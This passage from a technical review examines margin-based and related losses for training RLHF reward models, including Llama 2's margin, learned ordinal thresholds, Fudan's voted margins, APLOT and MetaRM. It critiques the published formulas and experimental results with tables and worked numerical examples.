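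For the experiment, three to five annotators compared each pair of responses. The researchers averaged the three most similar ratings and discarded pairs if even these ratings differed widely or if their average showed no preference. This left 6,766 training pairs. They trained reward models on these pairs, starting either from the language model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct or from a reward model they had already trained to predict helpfulness ratings of individual responses. The figures are RewardBench scores.

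| Starting point | Ordinary loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness model | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |

The margin loss did no better than the ordinary loss from the first starting point and only 0.3 points better from the second. The helpfulness model already scored 93.0 before this training, so only the scaled loss improved it.

From the first starting point, the margin reduced accuracy on the hard chat questions, which pair a good response with a great one, from 80.3% to 78.5%. This resembles Llama 2's loss of accuracy on similar pairs. But from the second starting point, the margin raised accuracy on those questions from 82.9% to 83.8%.

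These differences are small, and some may be due to chance. The researchers chose among several saved versions of each model by their scores on RewardBench itself, which gave every loss the same advantage. Data cleaning mattered about as much as the choice of loss. When the researchers put back the pairs with widely differing ratings, the best score fell from 93.7 to 92.7.

The results cast some doubt on Meta's explanation for dropping the margin. If margins help most when data are scarce, they should have helped with 6,766 pairs, far fewer than Meta had for Llama 2. But the two cases also differ in that the Nvidia researchers had a stronger base model and had removed most of the doubtful pairs.

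Wang and colleagues also used the three losses to train policies directly, by turning each into a version of DPO. The policies hardly differed on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, with scores of 52.8 for the ordinary version, 52.6 for the margin version and 52.9 for the scaled version, each with an uncertainty of about 3 points. For reinforcement learning, they used a reward model trained with the scaled loss but none trained with the margin loss, so they did not test how a margin affects reinforcement learning either.

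The way annotators give ratings also affects what a margin can represent. The same dataset contains separate helpfulness ratings for each response, and the differences between these ratings correlate at 0.90 with the strength of the direct preferences. But when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. A margin based on the difference between individual ratings would be zero for those pairs. Training on pairs derived from the individual ratings gave a final score of 92.9 instead of 93.7.

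### Target probabilities

A rating can also limit how wide a gap should become. The ordinary loss treats every label as certain, as if the chosen response should win 100% of the time, which would require an infinite gap. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, replace this with a target probability for each pair:

q = σ(γ × quality difference)

loss = −q log σ(gap) − (1 − q) log σ(−gap)

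The quality difference comes from ratings, and γ converts it to the scale of the scores. The push for a wider gap is q − σ(gap), so the loss is lowest when the gap equals γ × quality difference. Training narrows any gap wider than this, whereas a margin term never narrows the gap for the pair it applies to. If the quality difference is zero, q is 50% and training pulls the two scores together.

Kim and colleagues trained reward models on UltraFeedback, using GPT-4's ratings and choosing γ by validation accuracy. Compared with the ordinary loss, their method raised the average RewardBench score from 63.6 to 65.7 for a 2-billion-parameter base model and from 73.3 to 74.6 for a 7-billion-parameter one. The larger model's accuracy rose from 64.7% to 70.0% on hard chat questions but fell from 70.2% to 64.1% on reasoning.

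In best-of-N sampling, responses chosen by the ordinary reward models were best at N = 64, and for the smaller model their quality fell slightly at N = 256. With target probabilities, quality kept rising. This suggests that limiting the gaps reduces overoptimisation. However, GPT-4 both supplied the training ratings and judged the final responses, so the reward models may partly have become better at matching GPT-4's particular preferences. The researchers did not compare their method with Llama 2's margin loss.

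Their experiments with DPO are relevant to the removal of pairs of similar responses from Llama 3's training data. On MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 rates answers from 1 to 10, a policy trained on all the UltraFeedback pairs scored 7.40. Policies trained only on pairs whose ratings differed by more than 0, 1 or 2 points scored 6.93, 7.03 and 7.07. Training on all the pairs with target probabilities gave 7.53. However, filtering could help with SHP, a noisier dataset based on Reddit votes. Pairs of similar responses can therefore be worth keeping, although this evidence comes from policies trained directly on preferences, not from reward models.

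*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) proves that finer ratings have a statistical advantage if annotators' ratings are unbiased on average, an assumption it calls "wisdom of the crowd". In its experiments, reward models trained with more rating levels were more accurate on both familiar and unfamiliar data.

### Learning the boundaries between ratings

Margins, weights and target probabilities all require someone to choose how much each rating should count. The ratings themselves don't show that the margin for "significantly better" should be 3 rather than 1. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) determine this during training by adapting ordinal regression, a statistical method for ordered categories.

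Their method divides the possible score gaps into intervals, one for each rating, and learns the thresholds between them along with the reward model. The probability of a rating whose interval runs from a lower to an upper threshold is

P(rating) = σ(upper threshold − gap) − σ(lower threshold − gap)

Suppose the thresholds for seven ratings are −3, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and the gap between responses A and B is 2. The formula then gives a 27% chance that an annotator rates A much better, 35% for better, 20% for slightly better, 11% for equal and 8% for any rating that prefers B. (The figures add up to 101% because of rounding.) Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability of the actual rating. For a rating of "slightly better", this loss is lowest at a moderate gap. It keeps falling as the gap widens only for the strongest ratings.

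The researchers also tested an all-threshold loss, which adds a separate penalty for each threshold. If the gap should exceed the threshold, the penalty is −log σ(gap − threshold), which is Llama 2's margin loss with a learned margin. If the gap should stay below the threshold, the penalty is −log σ(threshold − gap), which pushes the gap down.

When the thresholds are learned, they and the scores can grow without limit, because once every training pair's gap lies in the correct interval, multiplying all the scores and thresholds by the same number greater than 1 lowers the loss. Afsharrad and colleagues prove this and observe it in training. They prevent this growth by adding a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared thresholds, which also keeps the scores from growing.

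They trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two datasets with ratings on a seven-point scale. The table shows their results averaged over the six combinations of model and dataset.

| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4 | 62.8 |
| Scaled | 76.8 | 62.0 |
| Fixed target probabilities | 73.8 | 59.9 |
| Learned thresholds, symmetric | 78.5 | 63.8 |
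| Learned thresholds, not symmetric | 75.1 | 60.1 |
| All-threshold | 75.3 | 60.7 |

Symmetric thresholds, which treat a preference for A and an equally strong preference for B as mirror images, had the highest average on both benchmarks. They were not the best in every combination, and the two other methods with learned thresholds did no better than the margin loss. The all-threshold results may reflect a mistake, because the method's printed formula gives "slightly better" the same target interval as "equal". It is unclear whether the code does the same.

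The scaled loss beat the margin loss on RewardBench in five of the six combinations, but the margin loss did better on RM-Bench in four. All the experiments used a single random seed. The main comparison leaves out the ordinary loss, so it doesn't show whether using a margin is better than not using one.

In an analysis of errors on RewardBench by Afsharrad and colleagues, the reward model trained with symmetric thresholds put 282 pairs in the wrong order, compared with 433 for the model trained with the ordinary loss. The average score gap on wrongly ordered pairs fell from 3.83 to 0.50, which they describe as an 87% reduction in the severity of errors. Part of that reduction probably comes from smaller score gaps overall, because the penalty on the thresholds also limits the gaps on correctly ordered pairs. Dividing each model's average gap on wrongly ordered pairs by its typical gap would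 give a fairer comparison.

The researchers also tested whether the gaps between a reward model's scores reflect the strength of preferences. They fitted thresholds to the gaps from trained reward models and used them to predict the ratings of 448 test pairs from HelpSteer2.

| Training loss | Exact rating | Within one level |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled | 10.9% | 37.1% |
| Margin | 16.1% | 48.7% |
| Fixed target probabilities | 12.9% | 47.8% |
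| Symmetric thresholds, learned in training | 29.7% | 72.5% |

Guessing at random among seven ratings would be exactly right about 14% of the time, so the margin model's gaps predicted the ratings on new pairs poorly, even though Meta introduced the margin to make gaps reflect those ratings.

Overfitting may explain some of the failure. The margin model predicted 29.2% of ratings exactly on its training data, almost twice its result on the test data. All the reward models in this experiment trained for five epochs. Wang and colleagues had found that training for more than one epoch on their version of the data caused overfitting with the ordinary, margin and scaled losses.

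Finally, the researchers randomly moved training ratings up or down by one level, altering between a quarter and all of them. The model with symmetric thresholds scored between 80.8 and 84.6 on RewardBench, compared with 84.3 when trained on the original data. The researchers credit the learned thresholds with compensating for the errors. But a one-level shift can at most turn a slight preference into a tie and cannot reverse it, so the result also suggests that ranking accuracy depends little on the exact rating.

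## Margins computed by models: strong preferences or hard pairs

Most preference datasets do not record how strongly annotators preferred a response, and collecting these ratings costs extra. Several groups have therefore used models to set the margin for each pair, but they disagree about which pairs should get the largest margins. One rule, also used for Llama 2, gives larger margins to strong preferences, where one response is clearly better. The opposite rule gives larger margins to hard pairs, where the responses are similar or the reward model does not yet separate them well.

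A reward model usually ranks pairs with a strong preference correctly even without a larger margin, so adding one may not improve the model much. Extra training on hard pairs could be more useful, but some pairs are hard only because the annotator chose the worse response.

### Measuring preference strength by vote

Wang and colleagues at Fudan University proposed an early version of the first rule in January 2024, in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of about 170,000 comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness. All ten started from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and were trained on the same pairs in different random orders. For each pair, they averaged the ten score gaps and called the result the preference strength, which is negative when the reward models, on average, score the rejected response higher.

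About 25% of the training pairs had a negative preference strength, even though the reward models had been trained on the labels for those pairs. To check the preference strengths, the researchers sorted the validation pairs by strength, divided them into groups of 500 and asked GPT-4 which response in each pair was better.

| Group of 500 pairs | GPT-4's agreement with the original labels |
|---|---|
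| Lowest preference strength | 16.4% |
| Preference strength near zero | 54.4% |
| Highest preference strength | 95.6% |

Reversing every label in the lowest group would raise agreement there to 83.6%. But pairs just below zero are about as likely to be labelled correctly as incorrectly, so it does not follow that 25% of the dataset is mislabelled. The ten reward models' votes are also not independent. Averaging them removes differences caused by the order of training, but not errors that all ten learned from the same data. GPT-4 provides a separate check, although it may share some of their biases.

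The researchers then sorted the training pairs by strength and trained a new reward model on each tenth. The models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two were about 50% accurate. Reversing the labels in the lowest two tenths made those pairs useful for training.

The other tenths all gave much better results, but the tenth with the strongest preferences was not the best. Training loss on this tenth quickly fell towards zero while validation loss rose, which suggests that the reward model was learning superficial patterns. The first rule would give these pairs the largest margins.

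### What the voted margin changes

The paper prints its margin loss as

loss = −[log σ(score gap) − m]

where m is the preference strength. The margin is outside the logarithm, so the formula simply adds m to the ordinary loss. The ten reward models have already fixed m before training starts, so adding it doesn't change the slope of the loss with respect to any parameter. Code that followed this formula would train exactly the same reward model as the ordinary loss.

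*Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same group, repeats the formula. It says that larger margins raise the loss and so widen the score gap, but adding a constant to the loss cannot widen the gap. The researchers report different results with and without the margin and cite Llama 2 as their precedent, so their code probably used the standard form, −log σ(score gap − m). The rest of this discussion assumes that it did.

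The follow-up also offers an alternative to the margin, a loss that converts the preference strength into a target probability, σ(m). Kim and colleagues used the same kind of loss with ratings instead of votes. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes to widen the gap on three pairs from HH-RLHF when the current gap is 0.

| Request, and the annotator's choice | Preference strength | Ordinary loss | Margin | Target probability |
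|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to study for a test: "That's a tough one" chosen over detailed advice | −5.86 | 0.50 | 0.003 | −0.50 |
| Help with a running routine: one clarifying question chosen over another | 0.003 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| A singer's home address: a refusal chosen over an address | 9.16 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

In the first pair, the annotator almost certainly chose the worse response. The negative margin removes nearly all of the push towards the wrong order but never reverses it, and if training on other pairs lowers the gap to −5.86, that push returns to 0.50. The target probability reverses the push until the gap reaches −5.86, so the new reward model learns to reproduce the average gaps of the ten earlier reward models, including any errors they share.

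In the third pair, the push at a gap of 5 is still 0.98 with the margin and 0.01 without it. In the experiments, a margin alone helped only slightly on the tenth of the data with the strongest preferences. Label smoothing, which treats each label as having a fixed chance of being wrong, helped more, and using both worked best.

The Fudan researchers report a slight gain from the margin for pairs with a strength near zero, which they attribute to better separation of similar responses. But the margins on those pairs are also near zero and barely change the loss, so they are unlikely to explain the gain.

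### Noisy labels and unstable policy training

The Fudan group compared the ordinary loss with four alternatives on the full dataset: a margin alone, reversing suspect labels, reversing them and adding a margin, and a margin combined with label smoothing on pairs of negative strength. They measured accuracy on the original validation labels, on GPT-4's labels for the same pairs, and on the pairs where the two sets of labels agreed.

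With the ordinary loss or the margin alone, accuracy on the original labels rose until about step 4,500 and then declined. At its peak, it was higher than with the three methods that corrected or smoothed labels. But accuracy on the other two validation sets fluctuated considerably under both losses, while the three other methods gave stable results on all three sets. The researchers conclude that training with the margin alone lets the reward model overfit noisy labels.

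But purely random errors in the training labels could not have raised accuracy on unseen pairs. The higher peak suggests that annotators and GPT-4 disagree in consistent ways, so some of what the researchers call noise may be the annotators' real preferences.

The group then used PPO to train policies against the reward models. When the reward model had been trained with the ordinary loss or the margin alone, the policy's KL divergence from the reference model rose rapidly and erratically late in training. The perplexity of its outputs, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, also fluctuated. With the other three reward models, KL divergence rose steadily and perplexity stayed fairly stable. Label correction steadied training even without a margin, so the margin does not seem to explain the greater stability.

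The researchers left out the KL penalty in all these runs to make differences between the reward models easier to see. The penalty might have prevented much of the instability. A steady rise in KL divergence doesn't show that the responses are getting better. When GPT-4 compared final responses to 100 harmful prompts, all four alternatives, including the margin alone, clearly beat the ordinary reward model. The gains on 100 ordinary requests were smaller.

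The Fudan group nevertheless recommends the margin for general use, saying it "almost always benefits all preference data". Their results support the narrower conclusion that a margin can help but doesn't protect a reward model from bad labels.

### Margins for pairs with narrow gaps

A simple way to favour hard pairs is to give a margin only to pairs whose gap is below the average in their training batch. Qin, Feng and Yang (2024) do this in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, using the average gap as the margin. On HH-RLHF, this raised accuracy from 58.9% to 65.2% for a reward model with 410 million parameters, but only from 71.7% to 72.0% for one with 7 billion.

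*APLOT* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2025) introduces a more elaborate method that accounts for how similar the responses are. It uses optimal transport, a mathematical method for matching two sets of items. Suppose several bakeries each have the same amount of bread, several cafés each need the same amount, and every delivery route has its own cost per loaf. Optimal transport finds the delivery plan with the lowest total cost. In APLOT, the chosen responses in a training batch are the bakeries and the rejected responses are the cafés. Part of a chosen response's share can go to any rejected response, even one that answers a different prompt.

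The cost of matching a chosen response with a rejected one is

cost = γ × similarity + (1 − γ) × [1 − σ(score of chosen − score of rejected)]

Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two responses' hidden states. The cost is high when the responses are alike or when the reward model doesn't score the chosen one much higher than the rejected one. The weight γ balances these two parts of the cost, and Li and colleagues got the best results with γ at 0.5.

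The method also rewards plans that spread each share over several routes, which makes the plan faster to compute. A pair's margin is then the cost of delivering its chosen response's share:

margin = sum, over the rejected responses in the batch, of (amount sent × cost)

### A two-by-two example

Take a batch with one easy pair and one hard pair. The reward model scores the easy pair's responses at 3 and 0, and their similarity is 0.2. It scores the hard pair's responses at 1.2 and 1, and their similarity is 0.9. Responses from different pairs have a similarity of 0.1. With γ at 0.5, the costs are:

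| | Easy pair's rejected response | Hard pair's rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Easy pair's chosen response | 0.124 | 0.110 |
| Hard pair's chosen response | 0.166 | 0.675 |

Each chosen response sends out a total of 0.5, and each rejected response receives 0.5. Matching each chosen response with its own rejected one would cost 0.5 × (0.124 + 0.675), or 0.40. Matching it with the other pair's rejected response costs only 0.14. With the paper's setting for spreading the shares, the best plan sends 0.466 to the other pair and 0.034 to the response's own partner. The margins are

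easy pair: 0.034 × 0.124 + 0.466 × 0.110 = 0.055

hard pair: 0.466 × 0.166 + 0.034 × 0.675 = 0.100

The hard pair gets the larger margin, as intended. But the plan puts little weight on the cost that makes the pair hard, 0.675, because that cost is high, so the margin depends mainly on how the chosen response compares with a response to another prompt.

This is a problem because the Bradley–Terry loss gives no basis for comparing scores across prompts. Suppose the reward model had scored the easy pair at 0 and −3 instead of 3 and 0. The gap would still be 3, so the ordinary loss would be the same, but the easy pair's margin would rise to 0.184 and the hard pair's would fall to 0.079. The formula therefore doesn't guarantee that harder pairs get larger margins.

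The margins may also be very small. The shares for each chosen response add up to 1/N, where N is the number of pairs in the batch, and no cost can exceed 1. In a batch of 128 pairs, the largest possible margin is therefore about 0.008, which would change the push on a pair by at most 0.002. The paper states the constraint on the shares inconsistently, so the code may rescale them to add up to 1 for each response. The margins would then be at most 1, compared with a maximum of 3 in Llama 2's larger set of margins.

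The margin may also affect training in a way that the formula for a fixed margin doesn't capture, because the margin depends on the reward model's own scores and hidden states. If the code includes this dependence when calculating the gradient, training will also lower the costs, partly by making the hidden states of chosen and rejected responses less alike. Li and colleagues treat the margin as a constant in their analysis of the gradient, so they do not explore this effect.

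### Results inside and outside the training distribution

For their main test, Li and colleagues followed the set-up of Yang and colleagues, who developed GRM. They trained a reward model, built from Gemma 2B, on 40,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback. The first row of the table shows results within the training distribution, and the other rows show generalisation beyond it.

| Test | Ordinary loss | Fixed margin | APLOT |
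|---|---|---|---|
| Unified-Feedback | 68.8% | 69.6% | 73.8% |
| HHH-Alignment | 70.3% | 69.8% | 81.3% |
| MT-Bench | 69.1% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| RewardBench: chat | 95.8% | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| RewardBench: hard chat | 37.3% | 37.5% | 42.5% |
| RewardBench: safety | 59.9% | 56.8% | 80.8% |
| RewardBench: reasoning | 64.8% | 72.7% | 72.2% |

APLOT's four RewardBench results average 73.2%, although the paper gives the average as 74.1%. The ordinary loss averages 64.5%, and the best version of GRM averages 70.8%.

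About three-fifths of the gain over the ordinary loss on RewardBench comes from the safety questions. The hard chat category contains trick questions and pairs with subtle differences, where the worse response often looks appealing but fails to follow the instruction. The gain there was only 5.2 points, and accuracy stayed below the 50% expected from guessing, even though a method for separating similar responses should be especially useful in this category.

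These gains are much larger than those from other margins, but Li and colleagues took the other methods' results from Yang and colleagues' paper instead of rerunning the experiments, so differences in training settings could account for part of the gap.

A larger experiment gives weaker support. Li and colleagues used APLOT to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the Skywork preference dataset. The resulting model scored 92.1 on RewardBench, slightly below the 92.5 of Skywork's own reward model, which is also built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. On RM-Bench, the APLOT model scored higher, 71.7 to 70.1.

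Training Skywork's model further with APLOT raised its RewardBench score to 93.4. (The paper prints 94.4, but this again doesn't match the average of the four categories.) The researchers report no comparison with the same amount of further training under the ordinary loss, so the improvement may not come from the margin.

In training on 40,000 Skywork pairs, APLOT passed 90% validation accuracy within half an epoch and reached 94%, while the baselines levelled off between 88% and 92%. A simpler version, which adds up a chosen response's costs across the batch without a transport plan, also beat the baselines, but by less than APLOT. Much of the benefit may therefore not depend on optimal transport.

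### Hard pairs with wrong labels

A mislabelled pair often looks hard because the reward model gives a higher score to the response labelled worse. A rule that gives hard pairs larger margins may therefore train the model more strongly towards the wrong order. The effect is limited, because a margin adds little to the gradient when the response labelled better already scores far below the other.

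Li and colleagues tested this risk by randomly corrupting 20% of the labels in a set of 20,000 Skywork pairs. Averaged over Unified-Feedback, HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench, accuracy was 76.2% with APLOT, 75.1% with another method, 74.0% with a fixed margin and 72.4% with the ordinary loss. Most of APLOT's advantage over the ordinary loss came from HHH-Alignment, where it gained 8.9 points, compared with only 0.3 on Unified-Feedback.

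The hard-pair rule tolerated random errors in this test. Real annotation errors may be more harmful because they are less random. For example, if annotators regularly prefer confident answers to correct ones, the reward model can learn that pattern and apply it to new responses.

Li and colleagues also tested overoptimisation with best-of-N sampling. They trained reward models on 40,000 Skywork pairs, used them to select responses from two Qwen2.5 policies, and judged the selected responses with a 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. Quality kept rising up to N = 405 with APLOT, but stopped rising or fell with some of the baselines once N exceeded about 19. The developers of the training data also made the judge, so it may share biases with the reward models being tested.

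Finally, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy with PPO and measured its average score on nine tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction-following. The score rose from 55.7 to 58.6 with an APLOT reward model and to 56.9 with Skywork's. APLOT did better on seven of the nine tests. These results are encouraging, but the tests don't directly measure whether people prefer the policy's responses, and the two reward models may differ in more than their margins.

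### Whether the evidence favours either rule

The two sets of experiments are not comparable. The Fudan group used an older base model, a noisier dataset and PPO without a KL penalty, and mostly presented its results as curves. Li and colleagues used newer models and different data, and did not use the Fudan margin as a baseline. APLOT's reported gains are larger, but the most impressive ones come from a comparison with results copied from another paper. The evidence therefore doesn't show that margins should favour hard pairs over strong preferences.

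A later method, described by Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, follows the first rule without a vote. It trains reward models for role-play, where a language model speaks as a particular character. The reward model keeps its ability to generate text, and the margin is

margin = log probability of the chosen response − log probability of the rejected response

The margin is large when the model is much more likely to write the chosen response than the rejected one. As printed, the formula sums log probabilities over all the words, so a longer rejected response tends to increase the margin even if it is no worse. Fang and colleagues report a 13% improvement over the Bradley–Terry loss in ranking preferences. But their full method also trains the model to generate text and adds newly selected or rewritten pairs to the training data, so the improvement can't be attributed to the margin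 alone.

*RMO* (Ru, Huang and Zhang, 2026) combines the two rules for policies trained directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Its method, Reward Margin Optimization, removes suspect pairs and some with narrow gaps, mixes wide and narrow gaps in each batch, and penalises gaps below the median. With DPO on a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 policy, it raised the length-corrected win rate from 54.0% to 59.8%. The printed formula for filtering out narrow gaps would keep them and discard wide ones, so it is unclear which pairs the method removed.

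Strong preferences and hard pairs are opposites only if the same model measures both, because a pair that is easy for one model can be hard for another. *Less is More* (2025) compares the gaps given by a separate reward model with those implied by a policy's own probabilities and finds only a weak correlation. Even when two reward models have similar RewardBench scores, one can give a wide gap to a pair that is ambiguous under the other.

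Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, use this difference to choose training pairs for DPO and a related method, SimPO. They rank each pair by

alignment potential = |gap from a separate reward model| − |gap implied by the policy|

This combined measure favours pairs that the reward model separates clearly but the policy doesn't yet. The policy's gap includes an adjustable scale factor. If the factor is very small, the ranking follows the strength of the preference, and if it is very large, the ranking favours the pairs hardest for the policy. When Huang and colleagues trained two policies on the top 40% of pairs, the combined measure gave better results than either gap alone.

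The absolute values protect against some labelling errors. In one example, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the correct one, while the policy favoured the correct one by 5.5. Without the absolute values, the pair would score 6.2 + 5.5 = 11.7 and become a high priority for training. With them, it scores 0.7, below the dataset's average of about 1.3. GPT-4's judgements also matched the labels more often for pairs selected with the absolute values than without them.

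A margin for reward models could apply the same principle by using a separate judge to measure the strength of the preference and the reward model's current gap to measure the difficulty. Neither the Fudan margin nor APLOT does this. The Fudan method fixes its margins before training, so they don't shrink as the gaps widen, and APLOT has no independent measure of which response is better.

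## Keeping scores apart as the policy's outputs change

Margins widen score gaps on the preference pairs in the training data, but the policy produces different responses as it trains. The second half of *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, the 2024 report that introduced the voted margin, proposes two methods that directly train the reward model to keep the scores of these new responses apart. One changes the reward model's hidden states, and the other, MetaRM, retrains the reward model between rounds of reinforcement learning without new labels.

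### Separating the hidden states of responses

Wang and colleagues plotted the hidden states of chosen and rejected responses and found that the two groups overlapped heavily. They concluded that the reward model was missing subtle differences. But some overlap is normal, because a chosen response to one prompt can be worse than a rejected response to another, and the Bradley–Terry loss compares only responses to the same prompt.

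Their remedy is contrastive learning, which teaches a model to give similar hidden states to versions of the same item and dissimilar ones to different items. In the variant called SimCSE, the reward model processes each response twice, each time with a different random 5% of its internal values switched off. This produces two slightly different hidden states, h and h′. The loss for response i is

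contrastive loss = −log [ e^(sim(hᵢ, hᵢ′)/τ) / sum over all responses j in the batch of e^(sim(hᵢ, hⱼ′)/τ) ]

where sim is the cosine of the angle between two hidden states and τ is a constant. Suppose τ is 0.1, the two versions of a response have a similarity of 0.95, and its similarity to the only other response in the batch is 0.9. The loss is 0.47. If the similarity to the other response drops to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.01. Training adds this loss to the Bradley–Terry loss.

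The contrastive loss doesn't use preference labels, so it separates two equally good answers as readily as a good one and a bad one. It also doesn't widen score gaps directly, because hidden states can move apart in directions that don't affect the score.

The researchers also applied SimCSE to the difference between the chosen and rejected hidden states. The output layer can rank every pair correctly only if all these differences point partly in the same direction, but the contrastive loss makes the differences from separate pairs less alike. That may be why applying SimCSE to the responses themselves gave the best overall results.

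With contrastive learning, rewards were steadier during PPO without a KL penalty, and GPT-4 judged the resulting policies slightly better. These results are only indirect evidence of generalisation, because they don't include the reward models' accuracy on unfamiliar responses.

### How MetaRM works

In *MetaRM*, a separate paper on the second method, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe the problem the method addresses. They sampled two responses to each of 1,000 prompts at several points in PPO training and computed the gap between each pair's scores. The variance of these gaps fell as training went on. Reward variance therefore fell too, which tends to slow the policy's learning.

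Dou and colleagues conclude that the reward model had become worse at telling responses apart, but the responses may instead have become closer in quality, because a policy usually becomes more consistent as it trains. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), which trained a policy on questions with known answers, 57% of the groups of eight responses were all correct or all incorrect. If only correctness matters, a perfect reward model would give every response in such a group the same score.

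MetaRM measures separation with what its developers call the difference loss, although training tries to raise it. For k responses to one prompt,

difference loss = (2/k²) × sum over all pairs of σ(|score gap|)

Each pair contributes 0.5 to the sum if its scores are equal and nearly 1 if they are far apart. The reward model trains on the original preference pairs, and each training step has four parts:

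1. Take a batch of responses sampled from the current policy and compute the difference loss.
2. Move the reward model's parameters, θ, a small step in the direction that raises the difference loss. The new parameters are θ′ = θ + η × (gradient of the difference loss), where η is the step size.
3. Compute the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss on a batch of labelled pairs, using θ′, and find its gradient.
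4. Discard θ′ and use that gradient to update the original parameters θ.

### Which pairs MetaRM learns from

A Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a known point, shows what this procedure favours. If η is small,

ordinary loss at θ′ ≈ ordinary loss at θ + η × (gradient of ordinary loss · gradient of difference loss)

The dot product is negative when the two gradients point in roughly opposite directions. Training lowers the ordinary loss by moving against its gradient, so a negative product means that learning from the labelled pairs also spreads out the scores of the new responses. MetaRM therefore favours parameters for which this happens.

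Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion but get the sign wrong, describing the dot product as larger when the goals agree. They infer that MetaRM learns more from labelled pairs that help spread the new responses. However, MetaRM pushes harder on the pairs whose gaps the spreading would narrow. At a gap of 1, the ordinary loss pushes with a strength of 0.27. The push falls to 0.18 if the temporary step widens the gap to 1.5, and rises to 0.38 if the step narrows it to 0.5.

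In a very simple reward model, MetaRM's temporary step makes the final gaps between scores narrower. Suppose the score depends on one feature with weight w, and annotators choose the response that has the feature 75% of the time. Ordinary training settles at w = 1.10. If the temporary step adds 0.1, MetaRM settles where w + 0.1 = 1.10, so the final weight is 1.0.

A neural network can also change its features. The gradient at θ′ contains a term that pushes the network towards features for which widening the score gaps between labelled responses also widens the gaps between new ones. If the code follows the published formulas, MetaRM's wider gaps would have to come from this indirect effect.

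The gaps widened in the experiments. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the ordinary reward model's gaps on the policy's responses were mostly below 0.2, while MetaRM's were more spread out. Both models were about equally accurate on held-out pairs from the original dataset.

### Repeated rounds on dialogue and summaries

The Fudan researchers alternated between retraining the reward model with MetaRM and training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy with PPO. In every round they used the same labelled pairs, which came from HH-RLHF for dialogue and a Reddit dataset for summaries. The table shows the percentage of cases in which GPT-4 judged the policy's response better than, equal to or worse than the response from the model before reinforcement learning.

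| Round | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 / 44 / 12 | 39 / 52 / 9 | 51 / 11 / 38 |
| 2 | 65 / 31 / 4 | 62 / 33 / 5 | 55 / 15 / 30 |
| 3 | 69 / 28 / 3 | 73 / 23 / 4 | 67 / 14 / 19 |
| 4 | 64 / 31 / 5 | 67 / 27 / 6 | 78 / 5 / 17 |
| 5 | – | – | 72 / 8 / 20 |

Performance peaked in round three for dialogue and round four for summaries. Each later decline was about one standard error, which is nearly 5 points for a 70% win rate on 100 prompts, but both GPT-4 and human judges found a decline in all three tests. In the fourth round on dialogue, the reward also kept rising while the perplexity of the outputs fluctuated, which suggests overoptimisation. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that they still need GPT-4 or people to decide when to stop.

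They then compared the policy from the best round with policies trained by ordinary PPO and by DPO. The figures are again MetaRM's wins, ties and losses.

| Test | PPO, judged by GPT-4 | PPO, judged by people | DPO, judged by GPT-4 | DPO, judged by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54 / 31 / 15 | 58 / 24 / 18 | 49 / 16 / 35 | 53 / 14 / 33 |
| Helpfulness | 65 / 30 / 5 | 67 / 28 / 5 | 58 / 35 / 7 | 56 / 34 / 10 |
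| Summaries | 62 / 7 / 31 | 54 / 19 / 27 | 59 / 6 / 35 | 66 / 14 / 20 |

MetaRM won more often than it lost in every comparison. However, its policies had three or four rounds of training, which favours it, as does choosing the best round. A fairer baseline would repeat PPO for the same number of rounds with reward models retrained in the ordinary way. In the first round, MetaRM's reward curve was almost the same as ordinary PPO's, so its advantage came from the later rounds.

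The out-of-distribution test used prompts from two other datasets, Oasst1 for helpfulness and PKU-SafeRLHF for harmlessness. MetaRM sampled the policy's responses to these prompts, but all its labels still came from HH-RLHF. It again beat ordinary PPO, with slightly lower win rates than on in-distribution prompts.

### Whether the original labels are enough

The difference loss does not depend on which response is better. Suppose the policy answers the question about ice with the correct response A and the confident but wrong response D, and the reward model scores D 0.1 points above A. Raising the difference loss pushes D's score further above A's. The push is strongest when the two scores are close, which is often where the reward model is least certain or the responses are equally good.

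MetaRM learns human preferences only from the ordinary loss on labelled pairs. It discards the parameters from the spreading step, so every lasting change comes from the gradient of that loss. This is safer than adding the difference loss to the training objective, because that could spread scores along features that had not been checked against any label.

But the labels are for old responses, and they may not show how new ones should be ranked. For instance, a reward model that has learned to favour length can fit the original pairs and still spread the new responses' scores apart in the wrong order. Its accuracy on the original validation pairs would not reveal the mistake.

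Neither paper reports the reward model's accuracy on newly labelled pairs of the policy's responses before and after MetaRM, which would be a direct test. The judges' preference for the final policies suggests that the wider score gaps were useful for the first few rounds, but it doesn't show how many pairs the reward model ranked correctly.

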